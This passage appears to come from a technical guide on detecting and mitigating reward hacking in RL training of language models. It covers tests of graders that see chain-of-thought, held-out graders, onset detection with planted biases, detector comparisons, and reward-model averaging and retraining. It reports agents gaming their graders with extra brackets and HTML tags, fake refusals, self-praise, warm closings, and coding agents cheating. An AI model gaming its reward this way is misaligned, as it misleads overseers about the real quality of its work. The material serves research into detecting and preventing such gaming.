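A developer may want to know whether seeing the agent's reasoning would change the grader's verdicts, perhaps after an accidental exposure like those at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The developer can test this by scoring the same transcripts with and without the reasoning. Some disagreement is normal, because a prompted judge may change its verdict after a trivial change to its instructions. The developer therefore also needs to measure how often two versions of the grader disagree when neither sees the reasoning.

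OpenAI's investigation made this kind of comparison. According to Redwood Research, the grader that saw the reasoning agreed with the blind grader about as often as two blind versions with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Redwood thinks the blind versions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison couldn't rule out an extra 1% of disagreement caused by seeing the reasoning.

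A larger sample could. Suppose two blind versions disagree on 3% of transcripts, and exposure raises this to 4%. One arm of the test compares two blind versions, and the other compares a blind version with an exposed one. The number of transcripts needed in each arm is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two disagreement rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, which means a false alarm one time in 20 if exposure has no effect. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which means the test would detect a real rise of this size four times in five. This gives

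n = 2.80² · (0.0291 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

Both arms can use the same 5,300 transcripts. If the same borderline transcripts cause disagreement in both arms, a test that accounts for this overlap needs fewer transcripts.

The number of transcripts needed to detect an effect grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a rise from 3% to 3.5% takes about 20,000 transcripts in each arm, and detecting a rise from 3% to 3.1% takes about 460,000.

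Disagreement rates also don't measure how far a score moves. Redwood suggests measuring the average difference between exposed and blind scores, using several prompts for each, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. This would indicate how much of the reward depends on the reasoning.

An average can still miss a large but rare effect. If 0.1% of transcripts mention a harmful goal, a random sample of 5,300 contains only about five. A better test would be to insert such a mention into the reasoning of a few hundred transcripts and see whether their scores fall.

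### Why an undetectable effect can matter

Unlike random disagreement, a consistent effect pushes the agent in the same direction at every step. In the simple model of training, a bonus of 0.1 points raised the share of the agent's answers containing the stock phrase from 1% to 50% in 46 steps. Even a bonus of 0.001 points would do the same in about 4,600 steps.

Detecting the bonus directly would be hard. If noise typically makes a grader's scores for the same answer with and without the phrase differ by 0.1 points, the developer would need about 78,000 pairs to find the bonus with the same power as before. During a long training run, the grader scores far more answers than that.

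Redwood makes a similar argument about exposed reasoning. If the reasoning's effect on the reward has a standard deviation one ten-thousandth that of the whole reward, Redwood estimates that training on a billion attempts changes the reasoning about as much as training on 100,000 attempts in which the reward depends only on the reasoning. The same ratio would apply to runs of other sizes. This scaling follows from basic reinforcement learning with small steps, but Redwood notes that the teams running the largest training runs probably know much more about whether it holds.

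OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* doesn't rule out harder-to-measure effects from letting the grader see the model's reasoning. Developers shouldn't keep showing the grader this reasoning just because a test finds no significant effect. Removing it from the grader's input is usually much easier than proving that including it does no harm.

### The gap between the training grader and a held-out grader

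A held-out grader scores a sample of the agent's answers at regular intervals but never affects the reward. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the held-out grader's scores fall, the agent is probably gaming the training grader.

The best held-out grader is an answer key. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent trained on school maths problems against a small prompted judge, which was given the correct answer and scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the agent's real accuracy on test problems peaked early. The agent had learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags.

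The gradient norm, a measure of how strongly each batch of answers pushes the agent to change, also rose when the gaming began. Tracking it could give a warning without a second grader, but according to the paper, it may sometimes be misleading.

For open-ended work, the held-out grader usually has to be another model. The developer should put both graders' scores on a common scale before comparing them, since a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Comparing only the averages is risky because a few answers with very high scores can strongly influence training.

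Wolf and colleagues compared the graders' whole distributions of scores, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The distributions became more alike at first, then diverged again as the agent moved far from its starting point. The average scores did not fully capture this divergence.

A held-out grader can't detect an error it shares with the training grader. For example, the fake refusals that Liu and colleagues found fooled two judges that had never supplied the reward. A held-out grader also becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of the agent, so it's worth reserving another grader for the final decision.

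### Reading the highest-scoring answers

Someone should also read the answers that the training grader scores highest, because tricks that raise the score will be most common there. A person who reads 50 of these answers has a 92% chance of seeing a trick that appears in 5% of them, and about a 40% chance of seeing one that appears in 1%.

People who read the agent's answers can notice things that nobody thought to test for, which is how Liu and colleagues discovered the fake refusals. But a trick may look harmless in a single answer. A reassuring closing phrase, for example, looks suspicious only when it appears in a hundred answers, so it helps to read answers from early and late in training side by side.

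*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested how consistently people recognise tricks. Five of its authors rated a particular trick as absent, emerging or dominant in each of 120 answers, without knowing when in training the agent had written them. All five agreed on 71% of the answers, and only one answer received both the lowest and the highest rating. However, the raters knew which trick to look for. An unknown trick would be harder to find, and readers may also miss errors outside their expertise.

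### Finding when gaming began

A developer who knows when gaming began knows which earlier version of the agent is safe to return to. In ordinary training nobody knows when it began, so the June 2026 study created training runs in which the starting point could be calculated.

They planted one bias at a time in the reward:

score = clean score + 0.5 · b

A prompted judge used a rubric to give the clean score. A second judge set b to 1 if the answer contained the planted feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained on either general instructions or health questions. The clean score was only a reference for quality, since the first judge presumably had its own biases.

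Gaming appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The researchers suspect that the agent rarely produced the planted feature in the other two and would have needed longer to discover it.

To define the onset, they tracked two quantities, both smoothed over five training steps:

- The first was the average gap between the full score and the clean score. They tried thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12. Because the bonus is 0.5, these mean that 16%, 20% or 24% of answers received it.
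- The other was how often the planted feature appeared among answers with a score of at least 0.99. They tried thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

For each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, the candidate onset is the first step at which both quantities pass their thresholds. The researchers used the most common candidate as the reference and reported the range from the earliest to the latest.

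The reference onset of gaming ranged from step 68, for warm closings on health questions, to step 478, for self-praise on general instructions. For four of the six runs, the 12 candidate onsets fell within 14 steps of one another. For the rigid format, they ranged from step 301 to step 443, so gaming had no clear starting point.

Tricks that often accompanied good work spread sooner. During the first 60 steps on general instructions, the odds that an answer contained the favoured words were 1.09 times as high for successful answers as for unsuccessful ones, and their onset came at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and the onset came at step 478. This makes sense because training for quality also reinforces whatever tends to appear in good answers, but the pattern comes from only six runs.

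The study also shows how a held-out grader can fail. The agent that learned to praise itself when trained on general instructions scored 23.7 on a test of instruction-following, while an agent trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising agent scored higher, by 10.5 to 8.5, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have kept the agent that was worse at following instructions.

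The researchers then gave several detectors the training logs without revealing the planted biases:

| Detector | Runs where it detected gaming | Total error over those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised investigating agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 167 steps |
| Claude Code, with one of four models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 steps |
| Monitor that reads reasoning and answers at fixed steps | 3 of 6 | 217 steps |
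| The same monitor, also shown the scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps |

The specialised agent compared early answers with late ones, suggested a trick, measured how often it occurred and narrowed down when it spread. With Qwen3.5-plus, its estimate was off by an average of 20 steps, and most of its total error came from the run with no clear onset. Claude Code using the same model had a total error of 198 steps, so the specialised method seems to have helped.

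The fixed monitor looked at three examples from each of 16 steps and judged each one separately. It missed half the runs, probably because a gradual change in style is hard to recognise without comparing answers.

These results don't show that a detector could stop gaming as it begins, because the detectors used finished logs, which included evidence of what the agent eventually learned. All six runs also contained gaming, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a detector would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

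Predicting the onset of hacking before training would give the developer more time. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that how often a coding agent cheats at the start doesn't by itself determine when cheating will become dominant. The onset also varied widely between repeated runs, so one safe run isn't enough to set a schedule for the next. Their simulator learns from a few smaller runs and predicts a range of onset times for a new one. They used it to order the training tasks so that the agent could train for 96.6% longer without hacking.

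### Averaging reward models

Once these checks show that a grader is failing, the developer has to renew it. One way to delay that failure is to build a more robust grader at the start. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same pretrained model, varying the order of the data and some training settings. They then averaged the models' weights to make a single reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

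In a simplified version of the theory, each reward model learns to use a given feature of the text with probability p. Averaging the models' scores gives the feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it an influence proportional to p². With averaged weights, a feature that 90% of the models learn has 81% of the influence it would have if all of them learned it, and a feature that 10% learn has 1%. Averaging weights should therefore suppress quirks that arise in only a few models.

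Ramé and colleagues trained one agent to write summaries using six averaged reward models and another using the best single reward model. The first agent won 79.4% of comparisons. The judge was a large language model that had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models, so the result shows better agreement with that model, not necessarily with people.

Scores from a held-out reward model, which was larger and had different pretraining, eventually collapsed in every case, but the collapse came later when more reward models were averaged. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse without improving the agent's best performance.

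Averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. In an example from Ramé and colleagues, the reward models all rely on a summary's length, so their average probably would too. Wolf and colleagues (2025) later found less benefit from averaging. They combined reward models from successive rounds of training and found that, with small models, averaging either the weights or the scores was not much better than using the newest model alone. Averaging scores helped more with a larger reward model. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Wolf's reward models had learned from different data in each round, whereas Ramé's had learned from the same data.

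### Retraining on the agent's outputs

A more direct solution is to collect new judgements of the agent's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. This again gives the agent some influence over its grader, because if its answers mislead the judges, the new reward model learns the judges' mistakes. Choosing queries independently of the agent's actions can limit tampering, but a misleading answer can still fool the person who judges it.

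Wolf and colleagues tested four rounds of retraining. In each round, the agent wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair, in place of a person. The researchers then trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and trained the agent against it. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

Retraining considerably reduced over-optimisation, though a small amount remained. In the first round, the agent's score from the large reward model fell below zero once the agent had drifted far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive after similar drift. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

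Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest comparisons or a fixed-size sample from every round. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing, so the reward model in the fourth round trains on four times as much data as the one in the first.

Returning the agent to its original state at the start of each round was the most reliable choice. Agents that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier gaming, even with a newer reward model, and their average score from the large model stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier versions gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A developer who discovers gaming should therefore go back to an earlier version of the agent as well as fix the grader.

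These experiments used small models and a stand-in for human judges that never changed. An agent could exploit the stand-in's errors, but it might also wear human judges down or persuade them to adopt new standards, which the experiments couldn't test. Retraining on people's judgements may therefore be less safe than these results suggest.

### A reward model that reads the agent's internal states

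Full retraining takes a lot of compute, and the new reward model starts to go out of date as soon as training resumes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model at every step and giving it the agent's hidden states as input. These are the numbers the agent computes as it processes text. The researchers found that answers with the same human preference label had more similar hidden states than answers with different labels, and concluded that these states contain useful information about quality.

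The reward model relies mostly on the text at first and gives the hidden states more weight as training continues. After each step, it trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest for each prompt, learning to prefer the highest. These updates change only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states, which keeps the computation low. An extra term in the training objective encourages larger differences between scores.

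With an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The agent's answers also became shorter, so the gain didn't come from writing more. On a test set of preference pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave the agent a win rate of only 26.4%, which suggests that the states provided real information.

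The main risk is that the reward model reinforces its own mistakes. If it gives 2 points to an answer that uses a trick and 1 point to a better one, it labels the first as the winner and trains on that label, which widens the gap with no human judgement to correct it. The rise in accuracy suggests that such errors didn't dominate in the experiment, but they could in a longer run.

The design also gives up blinding almost completely. Hidden states may reveal far more about the agent than its writing style does, and any training that changes them can change an answer's score even if the answer stays the same. A developer would therefore have to rescore the test items of known quality throughout training.

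### One model as player and referee

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, used one model as both agent and grader. They argue that a separate reward model makes training cumbersome, and that a fixed grader eventually holds back an improving agent. They also expected solving and judging to help each other, since learning to solve problems might make a model better at judging solutions.

The model trains on a mixture of three kinds of task:

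- On maths and coding problems, a program checks its answers.
- On sets of answers that already have a trusted ranking, it scores the answers and receives a reward for matching the ranking. The reward is the number of pairs it puts in the right order minus the number it gets wrong, divided by the total. With four answers there are six pairs, so getting five right earns (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.
- On open-ended requests, it writes eight answers, scores them all itself and uses those scores as the reward.

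The first 100 steps leave out the open-ended requests, so that the model learns to judge before it starts to score its own work.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this method scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.24 when trained with a separate reward model that wrote out its scores. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, it scored 16.46, compared with 12.08. But a Qwen3 model's average maths score was slightly lower with this method than with a separate reward model.

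Lu and colleagues also report that a version of their model trained without self-scored requests was a better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.15 against 83.55 on a benchmark for reward models. That version scored only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. This is evidence that solving problems helps a model learn to judge, but not that scoring its own work does. When the researchers left out the ranked answers, the judging score was only 62.39, so those outside judgements were essential.

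In this design, the agent and the grader may make the same mistakes. Each update to the agent also changes the grader, so the developer has no stable grader for comparison. Lu and colleagues intend the ranked answers to keep the grader from approving mistakes it shares with the agent, but those answers can correct only the mistakes they cover.

Both designs performed well on benchmarks judged by language models, but those judges may share the designs' weaknesses. A developer who uses either design needs an unrelated held-out grader and human readers more than a developer with a separate reward model does.

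### Responding to what the checks find

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The grader fails test items of known quality | Stop using it for reward until its errors are fixed, then rescore recent answers |
| The score changes with the author's name | Remove names from everything the grader sees, then test for a response to style |
| Withheld information changes the score | Find the leak, close it and work out how much training it affected |
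| The test for withheld information is inconclusive | Remove the information anyway and test transcripts where it is most likely to matter |
| The training grader's scores rise while the held-out grader's fall | Pause, return to a version of the agent from before the gap opened, and retrain the grader on recent answers judged by people |
| Both graders' scores rise, but readers find a trick | Replace the held-out grader with an unrelated one and add the trick to the test items |
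| Gaming returns after retraining | Restart the agent from its original state and train the grader on comparisons from every round |
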